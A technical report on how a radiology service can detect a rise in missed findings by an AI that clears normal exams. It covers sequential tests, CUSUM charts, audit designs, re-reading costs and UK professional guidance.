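Medical safety monitoring uses this kind of test for rare events. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied it to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, with an alert if a hospital's odds of death within 30 days were at least twice the expected odds. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five at two hospitals. In a study of US vaccination records described in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a sequential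 test detected a known bowel complication of a rotavirus vaccine after 2,589 doses.

The same review notes that Wald's test needs a stated size for the rise and a known baseline, and that neither may be available for a new drug. A later version, MaxSPRT, replaces the stated rise with whatever increase fits the data best. The conditional MaxSPRT also allows for a baseline that comes from a limited number of past events. A service that has already chosen its meaningful rise has less need of MaxSPRT, but most services would have reason to consider the conditional version.

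### The cumulative sum chart

Wald's test assumes a constant rate. In a running service, the AI may work well for two years and then deteriorate after a software update. The test would have stopped long before then. If the service had ignored the lower bound and kept adding results, the good years would have pushed the total so low that a rise would take years to detect.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. It was first used in industrial process control. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the version for rare events, in which C is the total, x the month's misses and k a reference value:

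C this month = max(0, C last month + x − k)

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

Here λ₀ and λ₁ are the expected monthly misses before and after the rise. For the imaginary service, k = 0.5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.72 misses a month, which is between the 0.5 expected at baseline and the 1.0 expected after a doubling. The total therefore tends to fall back to zero at the baseline rate and to climb after the rate doubles. The service raises the alarm when the total reaches a limit, h.

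Multiplying x − 0.72 by ln 2 gives the monthly change in the Wald test statistic. The chart is in effect this test, restarted whenever the evidence for a rise falls to zero.

The table follows an invented year in which the miss rate doubles after month 5 and the CUSUM limit is 4.

| Month | Misses found | Sequential test total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.31 | 0.28 |
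| 3 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.81 (stops, no rise) | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | | 1.28 |
| 7 | 0 | | 0.56 |
| 8 | 2 | | 1.84 |
| 9 | 1 | | 2.12 |
| 10 | 1 | | 2.40 |
| 11 | 2 | | 3.68 |
| 12 | 2 | | 4.96 (alarm) |

In month 2, for example, the CUSUM total is 0 + 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. In month 3 it would be 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, so it is reset to 0. The sequential test correctly indicates no rise in month 5, just before the rise happens. If the service had kept adding to the sequential test's total, it would have been only 1.62 in month 12, well short of the 2.77 needed to signal a rise.

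### Choosing the alarm limit

The service first decides how often it can tolerate a false alarm. It can't simply set a false-alarm rate of 5%, which has no clear meaning for a chart that runs indefinitely, because chance will eventually trigger an alarm. It then simulates thousands of histories in which misses occur at random, averaging 0.5 a month, runs the chart on each, and records the time to the first false alarm. If the average time is too short, it raises the chart's limit and repeats the simulation. Running the same simulation with an average of 1.0 misses a month gives the time the chart takes to detect a doubling.

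For 500 random re-reads a month, the results are as follows. The delays start from a total of zero.

| Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 years | 7 months |
| 3 | 6.5 years | 10 months |
| 4 | 15 years | 13 months |
| 5 | 31 years | 17 months |

Raising the limit by one unit roughly doubles the time between false alarms and delays detection by another three or four months. A limit of 3 or 4 seems sensible for a single hospital, which could tolerate one needless investigation in a decade. With a limit of 4, a company that ran a separate chart for each of 100 hospitals would get a false alarm from one of them every month or two, so it should set a higher limit or pool the data.

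A fair comparison for the chart is a service that completes one fixed sample of 9,100 exams after another. Its false alarms come about 34 years apart, similar to those of a chart with a limit of 5. But a doubling of the miss rate usually starts partway through a sample, and the normal months before it dilute the increase, so the service takes about 23 months on average to detect it, compared with 17 for the chart. If the miss rate rose tenfold, a chart with a limit of 4 would trigger the alarm within one or two months.

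An accurate baseline matters even more here than for a single test. If the service assumes 1 miss per 1,000 but the true rate has always been 1.4, it finds 0.7 misses a month on average, almost the same as the reference value. The running total then no longer tends to fall back to zero, and with a limit of 4, false alarms come roughly every three years instead of every 15.

The count can be distorted in the other direction if experts have not finished adjudicating last month's suspected misses. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* dealt with a similar problem in monthly surveillance by scaling down the expected number of events to allow for reports that had not yet arrived. An audit can avoid the problem by including only exams with a final verdict when calculating both the observed and expected numbers of misses.

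### Charts for enriched and mixed audits

An enriched audit finds misses at different rates in different score bands, so each band needs its own term. If the service expects a_h misses a month among the re-read exams of band h at baseline, and b_h after the rise, the monthly change is

Σ [x_h × ln(b_h / a_h) − (b_h − a_h)]

where x_h is the number of misses found in that band. The service can compare the running sum with Wald's bounds, or reset it at zero to make a CUSUM. The inverse-probability weights from the enriched estimate play no part, because the expected numbers already reflect how heavily the service sampled each band.

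Surgical monitoring extends this idea to individual patients. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, describes a chart in which each death or survival changes the total by an amount that depends on that patient's expected risk. A death raises the total most when the patient was at low risk. An audit could likewise make each exam's effect on the total depend on its score. Auditors would then have to set the alarm limit by simulation. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which applies such charts to the outputs of imaging AI, notes that no analytical formula for the limit exists when the probabilities differ between cases.

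Suppose the imaginary service divides its 500 monthly re-reads in the best way for an enriched audit, with 145 in the top tenth of scores and 355 below. At baseline it expects 0.87 misses a month in the top band and 0.16 in the lower one. For a doubling of misses in both bands, the sum changes each month by (total misses × ln 2) − 1.03. After such a doubling, it rises by an average of 0.40 a month, twice as fast as in the random audit.

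But the chart's ability to detect a rise depends on the choice of alternative. If all the additional misses have low scores, the same sum falls by about 0.04 a month, so the chart would rarely raise an alarm. The sum falls because there are too few extra low-score misses to offset the decrease from the top band, where nothing has changed. A fixed enriched audit would probably detect this rise, because it gives each low-score miss more weight.

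The remedy is a second chart for the lower band alone, set to detect the rise from 4 to 14 misses among 9,000 exams. Each low-score miss adds ln 3.5, or 1.25, to its total, and each month subtracts 0.39. After such a rise, the total climbs by 0.30 a month on average. A mixed audit should run both charts, with limits high enough to keep their combined false alarms at a rate the service can tolerate.

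### The July 2026 study of drift detection

Published CUSUM results for imaging AI look far better than these. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested the chart on breast cancer detection, using mammograms from the public EMBED dataset. The chart raised an alarm within five days on average after an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations in the measure they followed. False alarms came about 293 days apart. With an average of 40 samples a day, they expected almost no false alarms in 60 days.

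The chart tracked the test negativity rate, the share of exams that the AI calls negative. This rate comes from the AI's own output, so the chart did not need a true answer for each case, which Prathapan and colleagues present as an advantage. This also explains the chart's speed, because every exam contributes to the rate on the day it is taken, whereas an audit has to wait for misses.

An earlier experiment by largely the same team tested the chart with a label for every case. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tracked the AI's specificity on EMBED mammograms already known to show no cancer. They ran 1,000 simulations with 100 exams a day, and after 60 days they applied a filter that removed noise from the images. Specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, and the chart detected the change in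 three to nine days, depending on its settings. The fastest setting gave a false alarm about every 285 days. A slightly higher limit lengthened that interval to 990 days but delayed detection by one more day.

They chose specificity because the dataset contained too few cancers to follow sensitivity. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) charted sensitivity on EMBED and detected a fall after adding more patients from groups in which the AI performed poorly. Charting sensitivity requires knowing which patients have cancer, and a service that clears exams unread doesn't have that information.

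A chart of the share of exams the AI clears cannot replace the audit, because it would miss one of the three events that double the imaginary service's miss rate. The service takes about 925 radiographs a day and clears 333 of them, with a standard deviation of about 15. If the AI starts to clear only half as many normal exams, the daily number drops by 167, which would be obvious. If prevalence rises to 18.2%, the number drops by 30, or two standard deviations, and the chart should detect that within days. But if sensitivity falls from 99.64% to 99.28%, the AI clears only one more exam every three days. No practical chart of cleared exams would detect that change, although it is the case in which the algorithm itself has become worse at finding disease.

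Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reach a similar judgement about indirect signals in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, calling their relation to actual performance "highly unpredictable". They found 39 publications on methods for monitoring clinical AI, but only nine reported any test or use of the method in a clinic.

Still, a chart of the cleared share takes almost no effort to keep and can detect large technical faults long before an audit does. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports that a software upgrade to mammography equipment tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI would have recalled. Adjusting the AI's threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. The service should run this chart alongside the audit.

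### What to do after an alarm

The service should first check that the rise is real. In the invented year above, only 10 misses triggered the alarm, so a panel of experts could adjudicate them all again in an afternoon. The service should also check whether anything other than the AI has changed, such as the re-readers, the definition of a miss or the mix of patients. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a misleading result from the early days of US vaccine monitoring. The first analyses suggested that an older whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what the team expected from earlier studies. The team traced this result to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which were most likely due to improved data collection.

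If the misses are confirmed, the service should return to full reading straight away, because finding the cause can take weeks and about 20 patients a month receive a wrong report at the doubled rate. Vara's system makes this switch automatically when a signal leaves its range. Full reading also tests whether the alarm was right if the AI keeps running in the background with its results hidden, because the radiologists will then read all 10,000 exams it would have cleared that month. With the alarm set at 16 or more misses, one month of full reading would confirm a doubling 84% of the time, provided the radiologists notice the findings the AI missed as reliably as the re-readers did.

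Patients who already have a wrong report need a look back. The last month in which the CUSUM total was zero, here month 5, gives a rough start date. The look back should therefore cover at least months 6 to 12, and preferably a few earlier months because the date is uncertain. The AI cleared 70,000 exams in those seven months. At 2 misses per 1,000 exams, about 140 contained a miss, and the audit found 10.

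Re-reading all 70,000 exams may be impossible, but radiologists can start with the highest-scoring ones. If the top tenth still contains 60% of the misses, re-reading those 7,000 exams would find about 84, or one for every 83 exams. Among the remaining exams, they would have to re-read more than 1,100 to find one. If the confirmed misses share a scanner or a type of abnormality, or if the low-score chart raised the alarm, the search should start with that scanner, that type of abnormality or the low-scoring exams instead.

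Meanwhile, the service has to find the cause. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) recommends distinguishing a deteriorating algorithm from faults in the data or in the systems that deliver images to it. *RAISE* (2023), a set of proposals for radiology AI, calls for a full clinical review, an analysis of the model's past errors and a repeat of the original quality control study. For an AI that clears exams, repeating that study means measuring a new baseline miss rate, since repairing the algorithm or changing its threshold will change the rate.

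Once clearing resumes, the chart can start above zero so it raises the alarm sooner if the repair has failed. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave* used such a head start in a Poisson CUSUM of daily patient numbers. The imaginary service, with its limit of 4, might restart the chart at 2. If the AI is working properly again, the total will usually return to zero within a year.

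## What each design costs

The imaginary service needs 9,100 random re-reads to detect a doubling of its misses. These would take a radiologist somewhere between 33 hours, at the 13 seconds per exam measured in one study of chest radiographs, and 455 hours, at the 3 minutes allowed by a UK planning figure for all plain films. The service also has to handle adjudication and the occasional false alarm. If misses have doubled, about 10 extra patients a month receive a wrong report while the service waits for the result. Spreading the re-reads over more months lowers the monthly workload but lengthens that wait.

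### How long a re-read takes

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital. Without seeing the AI's results, they spent an average of 13.1 seconds on a chest radiograph in which the AI had detected nothing. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports a median reading time of 14 seconds for health-screening radiographs read without AI.

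Both figures are probably too low to plan with. Shin and colleagues left out every reading longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) dropped only the slowest 0.6% of Norwegian mammogram readings, and the mean still fell from 48 to 41 seconds. Medians also understate the workload, because the total time is the number of exams multiplied by the mean. In the German PRAIM study, mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal took a median of 16 seconds to read but a mean of 39 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

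Other sources give much longer times. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2 minutes from opening a normal chest radiograph to finalising the report at a Singapore hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for UK radiologists, put the output of a four-hour session at 80 plain films, or 3 minutes each, in *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022). The college based its figures on working conditions that include interruptions and teaching, and intended them for planning departments rather than judging individuals.

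| Source | Exams | Time per exam | 9,100 re-reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Chest radiographs, nothing detected by AI | 13.1 s (mean) | 33 hours |
| Sridharan and colleagues | Normal chest radiographs | 2 min (median) | 303 hours |
| Royal College of Radiologists | All plain films | 3 min (planning figure) | 455 hours |
| PRAIM | Mammograms tagged normal by AI | 39 s (mean) | 99 hours |
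| Hovda and colleagues | All screening mammograms | 41 s (mean) | 104 hours |

A re-reader who clicks through a folder of cleared exams and ticks a box for each might take close to 13 seconds per exam. But a service that mixes cleared exams into the ordinary worklist, to hide the AI's result from re-readers, has to allow time for an ordinary report. The Singapore radiologists needed a median of only 12 seconds for a normal exam when AI drafted the report, but the draft shows the re-reader the AI's result.

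The calculations below assume 3 minutes per exam, so 9,100 re-reads fill 65 seven-hour days. That is more than a third of the 180 working days a year that Hovda and colleagues allow for each radiologist position. At 13 seconds per exam, all the re-reading times would be about one-fourteenth as long.

### Adjudication and false alarms

Norwegian breast screening, where two or three radiologists meet to discuss each suspicious mammogram, gives an idea of how long adjudication takes. These discussions took an average of 2 minutes and 12 seconds per case. Hovda and colleagues budgeted 5 minutes per case for an average of 2.5 radiologists, or 12.5 minutes of radiologist time.

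If re-readers wrongly suspect a miss in 1% of exams, a random audit produces about 100 cases to adjudicate, which takes 21 hours. If they do so in 8% of exams, as the Moscow figures suggested, it produces about 740 cases, which take about 150 hours to adjudicate.

If a false alarm makes the service return to full reading for a month to check whether the rise is real, radiologists have to read 10,000 more exams, which takes 500 hours. Each completed sample has about a 4% chance of a false alarm, so false alarms add an average of around 20 hours per audit.

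A year-long random audit therefore takes about 500 hours in total. Clearing 120,000 exams a year saves 6,000 hours at the same reading speed, so the audit uses about a twelfth of the time saved. If re-readers overlook a quarter of the misses, the audit would need about a third more hours.

### Wrong reports while the audit runs

The service can complete its 9,100 re-reads in a month or spread them over a year and a half. The table assumes that the miss rate doubles just as the sample begins and that re-readers notice every miss.

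| Result after | Share of cleared exams re-read | Re-reads a month | Hours a month | Extra misses by then | Misses left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 9,100 | 455 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 months | 30% | 3,030 | 152 | 30 | 42 |
| 12 months | 7.6% | 760 | 38 | 120 | 222 |
| 18 months | 5% | 510 | 25 | 180 | 342 |

The last column includes the misses that would have happened without the increase. For example, over three months at the doubled rate, the AI misses findings on 60 exams. The re-readers find 18 of these, and the other 42 patients keep a wrong report. Even then, the audit has only an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled.

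A simple formula connects the cost with the harm:

extra misses before the result ≈ 9 / share of cleared exams re-read

When the miss rate doubles, 9,100 cleared exams contain 9 extra misses. If radiologists re-read every cleared exam, the audit produces a result after about 9 extra misses, and if they re-read one in ten, after about 90. A hospital that clears 1,000 exams a month and one that clears 100,000 will have the same number of extra misses before the audit produces a result if they re-read the same share, but the smaller hospital will wait a hundred times as long.

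A service that wants continuous protection has to repeat the audit. Back-to-back three-month samples take 36,400 re-reads a year, compared with 9,100 for a twelve-month sample. The shorter samples therefore take nearly 1,400 more hours a year, whether or not the AI deteriorates. If it does, they detect the change nine months sooner, which prevents about 90 extra misses. Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear would shorten all these waits, but at 500 re-reads a month the sequential test still took an average of 13 months to detect a doubling.

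### The four designs compared

The next table again assumes the highest-scoring tenth of cleared exams normally contains 60% of the misses. "Fastest result" assumes the service has unlimited radiologists.

| Design | Re-reads | Hours | Fastest result | Result at 500 re-reads a month | Misses found per 1,000 re-reads at baseline | Rises it may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9,100 | 455 | 4 weeks | 18 months | 1 | None because of their scores |
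| Enriched | 6,500 | 325 | 8 weeks | 13 months | 2 | Low-score rises, if the service trusts the score too much |
| Top-score-only | 1,500 | 75 | 6 weeks | 3 months | 6 | Any rise outside the top tenth |
| Mixed | 7,000 | 350 | 8 weeks | 14 months | 2 | Low-score rises well below 10 a month |

The random audit needs the most re-reads, but it is the fastest if there is no limit on the number of radiologists. The other audits have to wait for high-scoring exams, and the AI clears only 1,000 of these a month. The top-score-only audit needs 1,500 of them, so it takes about six weeks even if radiologists re-read every one. Enriched and mixed audits need 1,880. To finish in one month, an enriched audit needs 8,200 re-reads.

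Few departments could spare 455 hours in a month, so the column for 500 re-reads a month is more realistic. At that volume, the top-score-only audit detects a general doubling after about 30 extra misses, while the other designs detect it after 130 to 180. This is a large advantage if a service is sure that any deterioration will show up near the threshold. But if all the extra misses have low scores, the audit does not detect them, and they continue at 10 a month until someone discovers them another way.

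The mixed audit takes only 25 hours more than the enriched one and tests the low-score exams separately. The extra time seems worthwhile, particularly since the 60% assumption may be optimistic. With the shares found in the Norwegian breast data (19% and 41%), radiologists would find only 2 to 4 misses per 1,000 exams re-read in the top band.

### Are corrected misses a benefit of the audit?

When a re-reader finds a miss, that patient's report can also be corrected. At the baseline miss rate, finding one miss takes 1,000 re-reads, or 50 hours, if exams are chosen at random. It takes about 8 hours if they are chosen only from the top band, and more than 110 hours if they are chosen only from the other nine tenths of exams.

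In a random audit, correcting the misses it finds can matter as much as detecting a rise earlier. The faster of the two schedules above, which gives a result every three months, needs 27,300 more re-reads a year and so corrects about 27 more misses a year at the baseline miss rate. After three or four years without a rise, it has corrected as many extra misses as it would have prevented by detecting one doubling of the miss rate nine months sooner.

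Re-reading every exam in the top band each month would take 50 hours and find 6 of the month's 10 misses. The service could catch the same misses with the same work by lowering the clearing threshold so that those 1,000 exams go to a radiologist in the first place. Patients would then get a correct report without waiting for an audit, and the AI would clear 9,000 exams with about 4 misses among them. If misses near the threshold are common enough to justify re-reading every exam there, the AI is probably clearing too many exams.

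The value of a correction also depends on when it comes. A radiologist who finds a small tumour two months late may still help the patient, but a collapsed lung needs attention the same day. Holding the reports on sampled exams until the re-read is done avoids late corrections but delays those patients' reports.

### Small sites

A site that clears 5,000 exams a year would need 22 months to gather 9,100 re-reads, even if radiologists re-read every cleared exam. Re-reading them all would also eliminate the benefit of clearing them.

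An audit that re-reads all 5,000 exams for one year would expect 5 misses at the baseline rate. Its alarm would have to be set at 10 misses, which would detect a doubling of the rate only 54% of the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the rate would have to rise to about 2.5 misses per 1,000 exams. With a more manageable 500 re-reads a year, it would have to reach nearly 9 per 1,000 to be detected as often.

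Many real sites are this small. The 16 Norwegian breast centres screened between 5,635 and 24,857 women each in 2024. If an AI cleared half of these exams, the smallest centre would need more than three years to accumulate the 9,100 cleared exams required for a random audit at a baseline of 1 miss per 1,000. The largest would need about nine months. All 16 would clear around 124,000 exams a year, so they could complete a shared random audit within a year by re-reading 7.4% of them.

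### What pooling hides

Ten sites that each clear 5,000 exams a year could together get a result within a year if each re-read 910 of them, which takes 46 hours per site. Combining sites works well for a fault that affects all ten, such as a bad software update from the vendor.

An audit pooled across ten sites is poor at detecting a fault at one of them. If one site's miss rate triples while the other nine stay the same, the pooled rate rises by 20%, from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, and the audit would raise an alarm only about 14% of the time. By the formula for a known baseline, it would need about 165,000 re-reads to detect a 20% rise reliably, which is more exams than the ten sites clear in three years.

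Breaking the pooled results down by site still doesn't reliably reveal a failing site. That site's 910 re-reads would contain about 3 misses, compared with about 1 at each of the others. But if no site were failing, at least one of the ten would still have 3 or more misses about half the time by chance. Testing each site separately, with an alarm at 12 misses and a 5% false-alarm rate across all ten, takes about 4,900 re-reads per site to detect a tripling of the miss rate. That is nearly a year's cleared exams at every site.

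So small sites can share an audit of the software, but they can't use it to check their own scanners and patients. Their best local option is probably a targeted sample after a known change, such as a new scanner, though this will detect only large rises in missed findings.

### What the Royal College of Radiologists asks for

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the college tells UK departments to name a person responsible for monitoring, keep an inventory of AI software with version numbers, and regularly audit the AI's output against a reference standard. Ideally, that standard is pathology or the patient's eventual outcome, but it may be the radiologist's report. Departments should be especially watchful after updating software or installing new scanners, and should share their findings across hospital networks. The college keeps a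 registry that hospitals can use to find others with the same product.

The guidance gives no sample size or frequency. It says that both, along with the thresholds for escalating a problem, should be "locally defined" in governance meetings and proportionate to clinical risk and workload. A department could therefore follow the guidance with 100 re-reads a month or 9,100, and would not have to work out how large a rise in missed findings its sample could detect.

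Its worked example is an audit of AI that looks for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) on chest radiographs. In the simple version, staff review the radiographs the AI marked positive. In the more thorough version, language software searches the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax, and experts review any case where the report differs from the AI's result. Neither version could find a miss on a cleared exam, because the simple one excludes negative exams and the thorough one needs a radiologist's report, which a cleared exam doesn't have.

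UK hospitals can't yet let AI clear exams on its own. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK radiation regulations currently require a human to sign off each report. The usual discrepancy audits would disappear once radiologists stopped reading these exams, so they suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the exams the AI calls normal, but they don't say how many. They also suggest that seeing some normal exams would help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees could learn by giving second reports on them. Both would give re-reads some value beyond the audit, although a service that uses trainees would need to measure its baseline with trainees too.

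The college's example of a worrying change is a rise in disagreement between AI and radiologists from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles. If these percentages are shares of the audited exams, detecting the rise takes about 100 exams against a known baseline, or about 260 per cycle when comparing two cycles. An audit of 260 cleared exams would usually contain no misses, whether the miss rate was 1 or 2 per 1,000.

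The Royal College of Radiologists also advises that departments looking only for change over time may not need experts to settle every disagreement, provided they use the same method throughout. This is reasonable when disagreements are common. But if misses are rare and nobody settles the disagreements, re-readers who wrongly suspect a miss in 1% of normal exams raise the number of re-reads needed about tenfold.

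One of its case studies suggests a way to check software updates with hardly any re-reading. A department updated a tool that measures lung nodules on CT and compared both versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. A service that clears exams could similarly run a new version on a month of radiographs that radiologists have already reported. If the update lowers sensitivity enough to double the misses at the imaginary service, the new version would clear about 10 abnormal exams that the old one flagged. This check can't detect a problem that comes from new patients or a new scanner.

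### Does the audit cancel the labour saved?

The Royal College of Radiologists wants monitoring that does not "negate productivity gains", but a large audit could do so. If a re-read takes as long as an ordinary reading, re-reading a given share of the cleared exams uses up the same share of the labour saved. An audit that gives a result every month uses up 91% of that labour, and one that gives a result every three months uses up 30%.

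*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models how much work AI could take over, assumes in its base case that 40% of radiographs will need no human reader. Re-reading 5% of those radiographs would lower that share to 38%, and re-reading 30% would lower it to 28%, below the model's most pessimistic value of 30%.

The objection is stronger if the alternative to clearing exams is a radiologist who works with AI. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies and found that efficiency gains were concentrated in normal exams, which autonomous reporting would remove from radiologists' work. At the Singapore hospital's 12 seconds per normal exam, radiologists could confirm AI-drafted reports on all 10,000 exams in about 33 hours a month. Autonomous clearing would save those 33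 hours, but re-reading 500 exams without AI, at 2 minutes each, would take back about 17 of them. These figures are rough because they use medians, and a radiologist who spends 12 seconds approving a draft may catch few of the AI's misses. Still, a hospital should compare autonomous clearing with the fastest safe way of reading normal exams, which may not be the way it reads them now.

There is little direct evidence on cost. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found only one economic study, in which costs fell by 43.7% over five months. If its misses doubled, the imaginary service would have only a 38% chance of detecting the change within five months at 500 random re-reads a month, so a study that short could easily end before a deterioration was detected.

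The audit can shrink to some extent as evidence accumulates. Measuring the baseline takes many re-reads at first, but the service doesn't have to repeat that work for each new test. Past re-reads also show where on the score scale the misses are, which makes an enriched or mixed audit safer to design.

But last year's good results can't show that the AI got worse this month. Each new test needs fresh exams, and a service that cuts its sample from 30% to 5% after a good first year will have about 180 extra misses, instead of 30, before it detects a doubling of the miss rate. Cutting the sample makes sense if a long stable period has made a rise less likely, but that reasoning no longer holds when the vendor updates the software or the hospital replaces a scanner.

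A service could therefore re-read many exams at the start and after every major change, and fewer in between. If the imaginary service re-read 30% of its cleared exams in the first year and 500 a month for the next four years, it would re-read about 60,000 of 600,000, or 10%. Each major change would require another year at 30%, adding about 30,000 re-reads, so a hospital that changes its software or equipment every year would avoid few re-reads.
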